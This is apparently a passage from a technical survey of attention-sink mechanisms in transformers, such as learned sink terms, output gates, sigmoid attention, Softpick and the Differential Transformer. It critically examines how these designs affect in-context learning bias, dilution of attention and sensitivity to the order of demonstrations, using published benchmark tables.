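The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than one. The missing share, $a = e^z/(e^z + \sum_m e^{s_{im}})$, is exactly what ordinary softmax would give to an additional token with a score of $z$. No value vector goes with that share, so the head's output is

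$$\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j = (1-a) \sum_{j} \beta_{ij} v_j$$

where the $\beta_{ij}$ are the ordinary softmax weights. This is the earlier formula for a head with a sink, with the sink's value vector set to zero. The extra term is therefore a perfect no-op sink.

Unlike in ordinary softmax, the absolute level of the scores now matters. Suppose that $z$ is zero and 99 tokens all score 0. The extra term gets 1% of the weight, and the head writes at nearly full strength. If the same tokens all score −9.2, the extra term gets 99% and the head writes almost nothing. A learned $z$ of 9.2 has the same effect when the tokens score 0, so the head can write almost nothing without lowering all its scores.

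Fu and colleagues rewrite the factor $1-a$ as

$$1-a = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{m} e^{s_{im}} - z\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is close to one when the scores are high compared with $z$, and close to zero when they are low. An ordinary head with a no-op sink follows the same formula, with the first token's score in place of $z$ and the sum running over the other tokens. Fu and colleagues therefore compare the heads in an attention layer to the subnetworks in a mixture of experts, and the sinks to the router that decides how much each subnetwork contributes.

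### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, take this control out of the softmax. If $h_i$ is a head's weighted sum of value vectors at position $i$, the gated version is

$$h_i' = h_i \odot \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the rescaled residual-stream vector at that position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The attention weights still add up to one, but a gate near zero makes the output close to zero however the weights are distributed. A simpler version uses one gate value for the whole head.

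Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants of this idea. Each model in the next table has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token, and was trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam from earlier experiments, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Gate | Weight on first token (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
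| None | 46.7 | 6.03 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| One number per entry | 4.8 | 5.76 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One number per head | 7.3 | 5.79 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 5.80 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 5.92 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| Always above one half | 45.1 | 5.90 | 60.1 | 52.8 |

The gate with one number per entry nearly eliminated the first-token sink. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. The gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads instead left MMLU at 58.5% and GSM8K at 53.3%.

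The last row makes it doubtful that losing the sink caused all of the improvement. The gate in that row never falls below one half, so it can't switch a head off, and the first token kept nearly all its attention weight. This variant still achieved about half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity and 1.3 of its 2.0 points on MMLU, and only the gain on GSM8K disappeared.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a separate effect, the non-linearity that the gate adds. Without a gate, a head applies the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ in succession, which is equivalent to applying a single matrix of limited rank. A gate between them makes the combined step non-linear and so more expressive. Rescaling each head's output to a standard length, which also adds a non-linear step between the two matrices, raised MMLU to 60.2% without a gate.

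### What changes for the demonstrations

The formulas suggest that both designs could reduce one kind of in-context error, in which an ordinary sink with a nonzero value vector pushes every answer towards one label. A learned sink term has no value vector, so this bias disappears if the head stops using the first token as a sink. With a gate, little attention weight stays on the first token, so most of the bias disappears too.

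The designs differ more as the prompt gets longer. The learned sink term stays the same size while every new token adds to the rest of the denominator, so a longer prompt can make the head active, as with an ordinary no-op sink. The gate depends only on the vector at the current position, so added text affects it only by changing that vector.

Neither design stops demonstrations from taking weight away from the test input, which is also why the added constant barely helped the retrieval model of Gollapudi and colleagues. In the earlier example with 100 film reviews, 60 of them positive, a head with a no-op sink pushed a negative test review towards "positive" by 0.14. Replacing the sink with an extra term of the same score leaves that push unchanged. A gate fixed at 0.39, that head's output strength with 10 demonstrations, reduces the push to 0.07, but it is still in the wrong direction.

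A gate with one number per entry is a partial exception. If the value vectors of "positive" and "negative" labels differ mainly in certain entries, the gate can let one kind through and block the other, so it could correct a bias towards the common label or create one. A gate with a single number per head can't do this but still gave most of the improvement in the table, so correcting such biases is probably not the main benefit of gating.

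### Few-shot scores and very long texts

Qiu and colleagues describe all their benchmark results as few-shot, so the MMLU and GSM8K scores above come from prompts with demonstrations. The gain was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on far more text (3.5 trillion tokens), where the gate raised MMLU from 59.1% to 59.6% and GSM8K from 69.1% to 70.2%. Because both models in each pair saw demonstrations and there is no zero-shot comparison, we can't tell whether gating helped the model use the demonstrations or made it better at the tasks with or without them.

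The largest gains came on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests finding and tracking items in long synthetic texts. Qiu and colleagues trained their models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, which rescales the rotary position encoding.

| Text length (tokens) | Ordinary, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ordinary, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
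| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

At 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7, but this gap comes mainly from how well each model works with an altered position encoding. The two models were almost equal at 32,000 tokens before YaRN changed the encoding. Afterwards, the ordinary model's score at that length fell by 42 points, which dilution can't explain because the number of tokens was the same. The gap at 128,000 tokens is therefore not strong evidence that sinks impair the use of long prompts.

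Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models use the sink to adjust how widely they spread attention, and that YaRN disturbs this adjustment. They offer no rigorous explanation. This benefit should be small for a many-shot prompt that fits within the model's training length.

### Whether a sink restricts the other scores

A no-op sink can't change the relative weights of the demonstrations if their scores stay the same, but Fu and colleagues argue that training a model with a sink changes the scores. To keep a high score on the first token, the query vectors of later tokens must point close to its key vector, and the other tokens' key vectors must point away so that they don't compete with it. This leaves less room for queries to differ, and Fu and colleagues conclude that softmax distinguishes relevant tokens from irrelevant ones less precisely.

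How much precision a head loses depends on whether its query vectors can grow longer. If their length is fixed and each has a cosine of 0.9 with the first token's key vector, the part left for comparing other tokens is 44% as long as the whole query vector. If the other tokens' key vectors differ only in the remaining directions, a relevant token that would lead 100 others by 5.8 in attention score leads them by only 2.5, and its weight against them falls from 77% to 11%. A head that can lengthen its query vectors could recover the full lead and would lose only one of its many dimensions.

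Fu and colleagues support the argument with two-dimensional plots of query and key vectors. The vectors form two separate clusters in Llama and Qwen3 models with ordinary attention, but are more widely spread in gpt-oss and the gated Qwen3-Next. These models also differ in training data and other design choices, and a two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of variation in the other dimensions.

Fu and colleagues trained their own models, which provide a better test. The table gives the models' average scores on ten benchmarks. The last column is for the ordinary model trained with an added penalty when some heads in a layer were much more active than others.

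| Parameters | Ordinary | Extra term | Gate | Ordinary, balanced heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.54 | 40.31 | 40.43 | 40.82 |
| 1 billion | 42.59 | 43.27 | 42.69 | 43.35 |
| 2 billion | 45.46 | 46.35 | 46.30 | 46.83 |

The gate and the extra term both beat the ordinary model at every size, but by less than one point. At 1 billion parameters, the lead depends on a single benchmark of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ. The ordinary model got 47% of these right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Without BoolQ, the ordinary model would average 42.1, ahead of 41.6 for the extra term and 41.4 for the gate.

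A penalty that balances the heads improved the ordinary model more than adding an extra term or a gate did, even though the model still had to use a real token as its sink. The penalty also improved the models with either addition. Part of the problem may therefore be that many heads are rarely active, rather than that the first token serves as the sink.

Fu and colleagues found that mostly the same heads were active across different datasets. If that also holds between prompts, changing the layout may not alter the sink's weight much. But their results are averages over many tokens, which would hide a head that is active only at the colon before an answer.

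### First-token sinks that persist

Adding an extra term does not guarantee that heads will use it. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a learned term like that of gpt-oss to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. The term took most of the weight that would have gone to a sink in some heads, but little in others, where the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve on texts from four sets of tasks, mostly for AI agents, so they left the term out of the final design.

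Fu and colleagues mention the same problem in DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model in which the first token can still receive substantial attention despite a learned sink term. The constant push from a first token with a non-zero value vector could therefore persist in such models.

A likely reason is that $z$ is the same for every query vector, while the first token's score can change with the query. A head that needs a high threshold at some positions and a low one at others would still benefit from a sink on the first token. Qiu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a gate with the same values for every input left 36% of the weight on the first token. The comparison is loose because that gate scales the output by a constant, whereas the effect of $z$ depends on the scores.

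Open-weight models nevertheless use both designs. Fu and colleagues list gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 as having the learned term, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as having gates. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model that uses the design of Lai and colleagues, does without the learned term. This is not a full survey, and comparing the families wouldn't isolate the effect of the sink, because some also replace softmax in part of the network or differ in which tokens a head can read.

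### Models with stronger sinks

If sinks were harmful, strengthening them should make a model worse. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to make a first-token sink form sooner. One drops the first token's prediction from the training loss, which frees its vector to serve as a sink. The other reserves a few entries of the residual stream for the first token. It sets the first token's remaining entries to zero, and sets the reserved entries to zero for all other tokens, so every layer can immediately distinguish the first token from the rest.

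The next table compares these methods with gating in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. A head counts as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of its attention weight. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice benchmarks. They are also averaged over three learning rates for models trained on 20 billion tokens, and over each model's last three checkpoints for models trained on 100 billion.

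| Version | Heads with a sink, 20 billion tokens (%) | Score | Heads with a sink, 100 billion tokens (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52 | 53.2 | 86 | 61.6 |
| Gate | 1 | 55.3 | 2 | 61.6 |
| Reserved entries | 74 | 55.3 | 92 | 61.7 |
| No loss at first token | 54 | 54.4 | 72 | 61.6 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that a stronger, earlier sink helps, and that models with a higher share of sink heads consistently perform better. Their results do not support the second claim. After 20 billion tokens, the gated model had almost no sinks but performed as well as the model with the most. Among the ordinary models, the one with the fewest sinks (33%) scored highest, at 54.0, while the one with the most (68%) scored 53.4.

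After 100 billion tokens, the averages differ by 0.1 points. This gap is too small to need explaining, since the ordinary model's score varied by 0.5 between its last three saved versions. Reserving 16 entries instead of 32 gave 61.3. Peng and colleagues write that their methods still consistently beat the ordinary model at this stage, but these averages don't show this.

LAMBADA, a benchmark outside the average, did show a lasting difference. It tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and is meant to require the whole passage as context. After 100 billion tokens, the ordinary model scored 48.9%, compared with 51.5% with a gate, 50.3% with reserved entries and 51.0% without the loss at the first token. Since models with and without sinks both improved, removing the sink can't be the common cause. The common cause may instead be that the first token no longer has to serve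 as both ordinary text and a sink.

Peng and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the beginning-of-sequence token from a trained model's input. In Mistral 7B, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 87% to 2%, but average prediction loss on short texts improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They suggest that Mistral, whose heads attend only to a sliding window of text, learned other ways to switch heads off. Later tokens may have become sinks instead, which this count would not include. Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its sinks without the token, but its loss rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

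In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for weakening sinks without removing them. They think the near-identical first-token vectors limit how well attention can adapt to the text. Their method masks some of the entries that the rescaling step before attention amplifies most. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, it raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9% without further training. The masking also makes the first token's vector less rigid, so this small gain can't be credited to the weaker sink alone.

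### Tests that use demonstrations

Only Qiu and colleagues state that the benchmark prompts in their comparisons of models with and without these designs were few-shot. RULER tests retrieval and tracking, and the perplexity results measure general prediction. Most of the other benchmarks can be run with or without demonstrations, but an average score doesn't show how much a model relied on them. None of the results above comes from changing the number, order or labels of the demonstrations.

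Lai and colleagues report in-context learning scores for prompts of 128,000 tokens, but neither of the two models compared had the learned sink term. Their model, which selects blocks of text and reads at most 2,048 tokens per head at each position, scored 72.8, against 70.4 for a model with full attention. The result therefore concerns a different part of their design, the limit on how many tokens enter the softmax.

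Qiu and colleagues released ordinary and gated models trained on the same data, which allows a direct test. One could give both models the film-review prompt with 20 positive and 10 negative demonstrations, then lengthen it while keeping the 2:1 ratio. If the first token's value vector causes a bias towards "positive", the ordinary model should show it even in short prompts, and the gated model should show much less. If the bias comes from heads that become active as their sink loses attention weight, the two models should start out alike and diverge as the prompt grows. If the test input loses attention weight to the demonstrations, both models should get worse at telling good reviews from bad ones.

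## Attention without ordinary softmax weights, and its effect on in-context errors

A learned sink term or a single gate per head changes the size of the head's output, but not how the head divides its weight between the test input and the demonstrations. Three other designs compute the weights differently. Sigmoid attention computes each token's weight separately, Softpick can give a token zero weight, and the Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another. A design can remove the sink without preventing dilution, and vice versa.

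### Scoring each token separately

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, replaced softmax with

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij} + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ij}+b)}}$$

Each weight depends only on that token's own score, and the weights don't have to add up to one. The offset $b$ keeps the output small at the start of training, when scores are close to zero. Without it, every token would get a weight of about one half, and a head attending to 4,096 tokens would output about half the sum of their value vectors. Setting $b = -\log n$ gives each of $n$ tokens a weight of about $1/n$.

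Without softmax normalisation, an attention head can give every token a low weight, so it doesn't need a sink when no token is relevant. Gu and colleagues found that removing normalisation from attention shrank the sinks and restoring it brought them back.

Whether sigmoid attention prevents dilution depends on how $n$ is set. If $n$ is the length of the prompt, a token's weight is $e^s/(e^s+n)$, which approaches zero as the prompt grows. In the language models, $n$ was the training length, so the offset was fixed and a token's weight depended only on its score, not on the number of other tokens. But the combined weight of the other tokens grows without limit as more are added, so the relevant token's share of the output falls. If each irrelevant token has a weight of 0.001, a hundred of them have a combined weight of 0.1, and ten thousand have a combined weight of 10.

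Sigmoid attention doesn't make that share fall more slowly either. For two tokens with scores $s_1 > s_2$, the ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2} = e^{s_1-s_2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{s_2+b}}{1+e^{s_1+b}}$$

The last factor is below one, so the ratio is smaller than the $e^{s_1-s_2}$ that softmax gives. With the same scores, the test input therefore stands out from the demonstrations no more than it does under softmax. A trained model could compensate by learning scores that are further apart.

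A speech-recognition experiment suggests that a fixed offset can also cause problems on long inputs. Ramapuram and colleagues trained models on recordings averaging 10 to 15 seconds and tested them on others longer than 30 seconds. With rotary position encoding, the word error rate was 9.5% for softmax, 8.6% for sigmoid attention with $b = -\log n$, and 21.8% for sigmoid attention with a fixed offset learned by each layer. The learned offset caused no such failure with two other position encodings.

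Two of their language benchmarks, both sets of factual questions, used one demonstration in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training length | TriviaQA, softmax | TriviaQA, sigmoid | WebQS, softmax | WebQS, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2,048 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| 1 billion, output rescaled | 4,096 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 16.0 |
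| 7 billion, output rescaled | 4,096 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

Training was slightly unstable at 1 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens, and sigmoid attention averaged 48.2% over all benchmarks, against 49.2% for softmax. Rescaling each attention layer's output vector to a standard length fixed this. But after rescaling, only each token's share of the total weight matters, so a token gains nothing from keeping its weight in a long prompt. A single demonstration also can't reveal dilution or order sensitivity, so these results show only that sigmoid attention is a workable replacement for softmax.

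### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, use a function that can produce exact zeros:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ e^{s_{ij}}-1)}{\sum_{m \le i} \lvert e^{s_{im}}-1 \rvert}$$

A token with a negative score gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than one. If every score is negative, the head outputs zero. Zuhri and colleagues kept the negative scores in the denominator so that training could still adjust them. Otherwise, a head whose scores had all become negative might never become active again.

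Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 and all the others have a score of −2. The next table shows the output of both functions for these scores.

| Other tokens | Softmax, relevant token | Softmax, all others | Softpick, relevant token | Softpick, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 6% | 69% | 0% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 87% | 2.2% | 0% |

Softpick dilutes the relevant token's weight faster than softmax does, because each irrelevant token adds 0.86 to the denominator instead of 0.14. However, the irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to Softpick's output. With 1,000 of them, a softmax head outputs mostly irrelevant content, while a Softpick head outputs the right content at a very small magnitude. Zuhri and colleagues call this shrinking "underscoring".

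That protection works only if the irrelevant tokens score below zero. In the earlier example with 100 film reviews, 60 of them positive, each demonstration scored 2 and the negative test review scored 3. These scores are all above zero, so Softpick gives nearly the same result as softmax without a sink, a push of 0.17 towards "positive".

Softpick removes the first-token sink. On average, 63% of softmax heads in the 340-million-parameter model and 15% in the 1.8-billion-parameter model gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight, while no Softpick heads did at either size. Shorter training runs at the smaller size help explain why.

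| Attention function | Heads with a sink (%) |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9 |
| Zero weight for negative scores, total still one | 25.6 |
| Softmax with a constant in the denominator | 16.4 |
| Softmax with a learned term in the denominator | 8.8 |
| Softmax with a gate | 2.0 |
| Softpick | 0.0 |

The second row shows that exact zeros aren't enough to prevent sinks if the remaining weights must add up to one. This fits the usual explanation of sinks.

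Softpick and softmax performed about equally at 340 million parameters, but at 1.8 billion Softpick did worse on all five benchmarks, including LAMBADA, where its accuracy was 43.5% against 49.4% for softmax. Softpick also did not improve retrieval of a passkey hidden in a long text, although the example above might suggest that it would. It scored 94.0% at 890 tokens and 66.5% at 4,167 tokens, compared with 95.5% and 70.5% for softmax.

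Zuhri and colleagues suggest that underscoring and inactive heads may be responsible. By the end of training, half the heads in the larger model output almost nothing for at least 95% of tokens. Removing those heads barely affected the model, so they were probably wasted. In the smaller model, removing the 23% of heads that met the same criterion cut LAMBADA accuracy from 37.0% to 18.9%, so a head that is inactive most of the time can still be important. These benchmarks don't vary the demonstrations, so they don't show whether Softpick changes in-context errors.

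### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Transformer*, give each head two sets of query and key vectors. Each set produces its own softmax weights, and the head uses the difference:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \alpha^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\,\alpha^{(2)}_{ij}$$

$\lambda$ is learned, starting at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep ones. The weights of irrelevant tokens should mostly cancel when they are similar in both sets. In a talk about the design, Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to softmax.

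Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be a relevant token's weights in the two sets. The differences add up to $1-\lambda$, so the token's share of the total is

$$\frac{w_1 - \lambda w_2}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, a token with 10% of the first set and 1% of the second ends up with 46%. The share can be at most $w_1/(1-\lambda)$, which is five times the original weight in this case. Since $w_1$ comes from an ordinary softmax, it still approaches zero as the prompt grows, so subtraction with a fixed $\lambda$ below one only delays dilution.

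Subtraction could still correct a bias towards the common label. If the second set of weights in the example of 100 film reviews is spread evenly over all the tokens, and the weights left after subtraction are rescaled to sum to one, the push towards "positive" falls from 0.17 to 0.09 with $\lambda = 0.8$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it becomes a push of 0.01 towards "negative", the correct answer. These figures are calculated from the formula, and a trained model may use its second set of weights differently.

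The retrieval experiments support the idea that subtraction reduces the weight on irrelevant text. When the answer was at the end of the context, its attention weight was 9% in an ordinary model and 40% in the Differential Transformer, while the weight on irrelevant text was 49% in the ordinary model and 1% in the Differential Transformer. Both models could find a single fact in 4,000 tokens. With six facts in the text and questions about two of them, the ordinary model was right 55% of the time and the Differential Transformer 85%.

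The effect on the sink is less clear. If the first token had similar weights in both sets, they would mostly cancel, but Ye and colleagues measured only related quantities. The largest attention score fell from 318 to 39, and the largest entry in the residual stream fell from 3,609 to 1,688, which was still about 1,400 times the median. Such entries can occur with or without a sink, so these figures don't show what happened to it.

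### Many-shot accuracy and the order of demonstrations

Ye and colleagues also tested how well the Differential Transformer learns from demonstrations. They trained it and an ordinary model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on the same 350 billion tokens, then extended both to contexts of 64,000 tokens. On four classification tasks with 6 to 150 possible labels, they increased the number of demonstrations from one until the prompt was full. The Differential Transformer was more accurate throughout, and its average accuracy was 5.2% to 21.6% higher, depending on the task.

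To test the effect of order, Ye and colleagues rearranged the same demonstrations at random. On TREC, the dataset with six question types, the gap between the best and worst orders was much smaller for the Differential Transformer, whether the labels came in random order or the prompt alternated between them. Its results also varied less on the other three tasks. Ye and colleagues plot these gaps but don't state their sizes.

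Higher accuracy could explain some of the greater stability, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. Comparing orders at equal accuracy would help, as would counting which labels the models chose too often. The test covers only classification, and Chung and colleagues found that order still mattered for worked maths solutions in prompts with up to 128 demonstrations.

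The benefit was smaller in short prompts. On seven standard benchmarks, the Differential Transformer led by 0.8 points without demonstrations (56.2% against 55.4%) and by 1.6 points with five (58.0% against 56.4%). Nearly all of the increase in its lead comes from BoolQ; without it, the lead is 1.4 points with no demonstrations and 1.5 with five. The design seems to help about equally with and without demonstrations, so its few-shot lead isn't evidence that it uses them better.

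Some order effects would probably also survive a change of attention function. Gao and Gao found that the heads that read labels in Qwen3-4B give late demonstrations attention scores 0.5 to 0.85 higher than early ones before softmax, so the last of twelve demonstrations gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, other things being equal. Softpick would widen this gap slightly. Subtraction would narrow it only if the second set of weights favoured late demonstrations more strongly than the first set. In Qwen3-4B, other heads cancel the preference on average, but reordering the demonstrations still changed the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

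### Later versions of the Differential Transformer

In *Shared DIFF Transformer*, Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive both sets of queries and keys from shared matrices, with a small learned adjustment for each set. They report that this raised many-shot accuracy by 1.5% to 3.3% over the original design on the same four tasks. On TREC, variation between orders fell by 34% for randomly arranged demonstrations and by 42% for alternating labels.

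Cang and colleagues report the same retrieval scores for the ordinary and original differential models as Ye and colleagues, and several of the same validation losses. They probably copied these figures, so their work is not an independent replication of the 2024 comparison. No independent replication of the order test seems to be available.

The order test used the first version of the model, which rescales the output of every head to a standard length. The designers have since changed this step. *Differential Transformer V2* explains that if value vectors are uncorrelated and a head spreads its weight evenly over $n$ tokens, its output is only $1/\sqrt{n}$ as large as when it attends to one. At 10,000 tokens, rescaling would therefore enlarge the output a hundredfold, even when the output contains nothing useful.

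Ye and colleagues dropped this step from the second version because it could destabilise the late stages of large-scale training. In the first version, removing it had raised the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.062 to 3.122, above the ordinary model's 3.087. The second version also adds parameters for the second set of queries. Because of these changes, the 2024 results on order may not carry over to it.

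### Hybrids of linear and gated attention

Some 2026 models remove softmax from most of their layers. Kimi K3, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes, has 93 layers and accepts a million tokens. In 69 of the layers, a linear attention mechanism stores the earlier text in a matrix of fixed size. In simplified form, the matrix and the output at position $i$ are

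$$S_i = \mathrm{Diag}(a_i)\,S_{i-1} + k_i v_i^\top, \qquad o_i = S_i^\top q_i$$

Each new token adds its key and value to the matrix, and the factors $a_i$, between zero and one, make older content fade. Kimi K3 also removes outdated content before writing new content, and it gates the output. The other 24 layers use gated softmax attention over the whole text.

The linear layers have no fixed total to distribute, so they don't need a sink. They also avoid softmax dilution, but they store the demonstrations in a fixed-size matrix, where early ones may fade. With a decay factor of 0.999 per token, 37% of a demonstration's contribution would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The factors depend on the text, so a model can learn to preserve useful information, and the softmax layers can still read early demonstrations directly. A recency bias is therefore possible in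 such models but not inevitable.

### Sinks, large activations and position bias in very small models

In September 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested whether these properties change together. It compared four models of about one million parameters: one with ordinary softmax, one with a gate, a hybrid of linear and gated layers, and a version of the hybrid in which each layer can select from the outputs of earlier ones. The models trained on sequences of 96 tokens and had to find the value paired with a given key. Picking a value from the text at random would score 25%.

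| Model | Weight on first token (%) | Largest activation | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.6 | 74.9 | 32.0 |
| Softmax with gate | 26.1 | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| Hybrid | 18.3 | 97.9 | 6.0 |
| Hybrid with selection across layers | 20.2 | 38.9 | 5.7 |

Large activations and sinks are fairly clearly separate. The gate halved the largest activation, while the change in the sink was well within the variation between training runs. Three runs of the ordinary model put 46%, 9% and 41% of the attention weight on the first token. Selection across layers reduced the largest activation by 60% without weakening the sink.

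The evidence on position bias is weaker. At the training length, the ordinary model found facts near the start 10.9 points more often than facts near the end, but this difference had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across runs. At 768 tokens, it found facts near the end 15.2 points more often. The paper's text describes the gated model as even more biased towards the end at that length, but its tables show almost equal recall for the first and last quarters. The hybrids never learned the task, so their results are not evidence about position bias.

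Gating did not produce the large drop in first-token weight that Qiu and colleagues found. The gates in the small model stayed mostly open, averaging 0.69, compared with 0.12 in their much larger model. The small models therefore can't show what happens once gates have learned to close.

A further comparison changed only the training objective. When the ordinary model was trained to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9%, but recall hardly changed, at 33.3% compared with 32.0%. In this set-up, a much weaker sink neither helped nor harmed retrieval, but both models were so close to the 25% level that a small effect would be hard to detect.

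### Demonstrated and expected improvements

Among these designs, only the Differential Transformer has been compared directly with an ordinary model on many-shot errors and sensitivity to the order of demonstrations. It made fewer classification errors and its results varied less between orders, but the tests were run by its designers on models of about 3 billion parameters. Its better retrieval suggests that it improved partly by putting less weight on irrelevant text, but nobody has shown that a weaker attention sink contributed.

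We have only expectations about how these methods affect errors with a predictable direction. Sigmoid attention and Softpick should remove any constant push towards one label that comes from the first token's value vector, since heads no longer need that token as a sink. Neither should do much to reduce a bias towards the most common label when all the demonstrations have high scores, but subtraction might. Testing these predictions would require training matched models, varying the labels and prompt length, and counting the errors in each direction.
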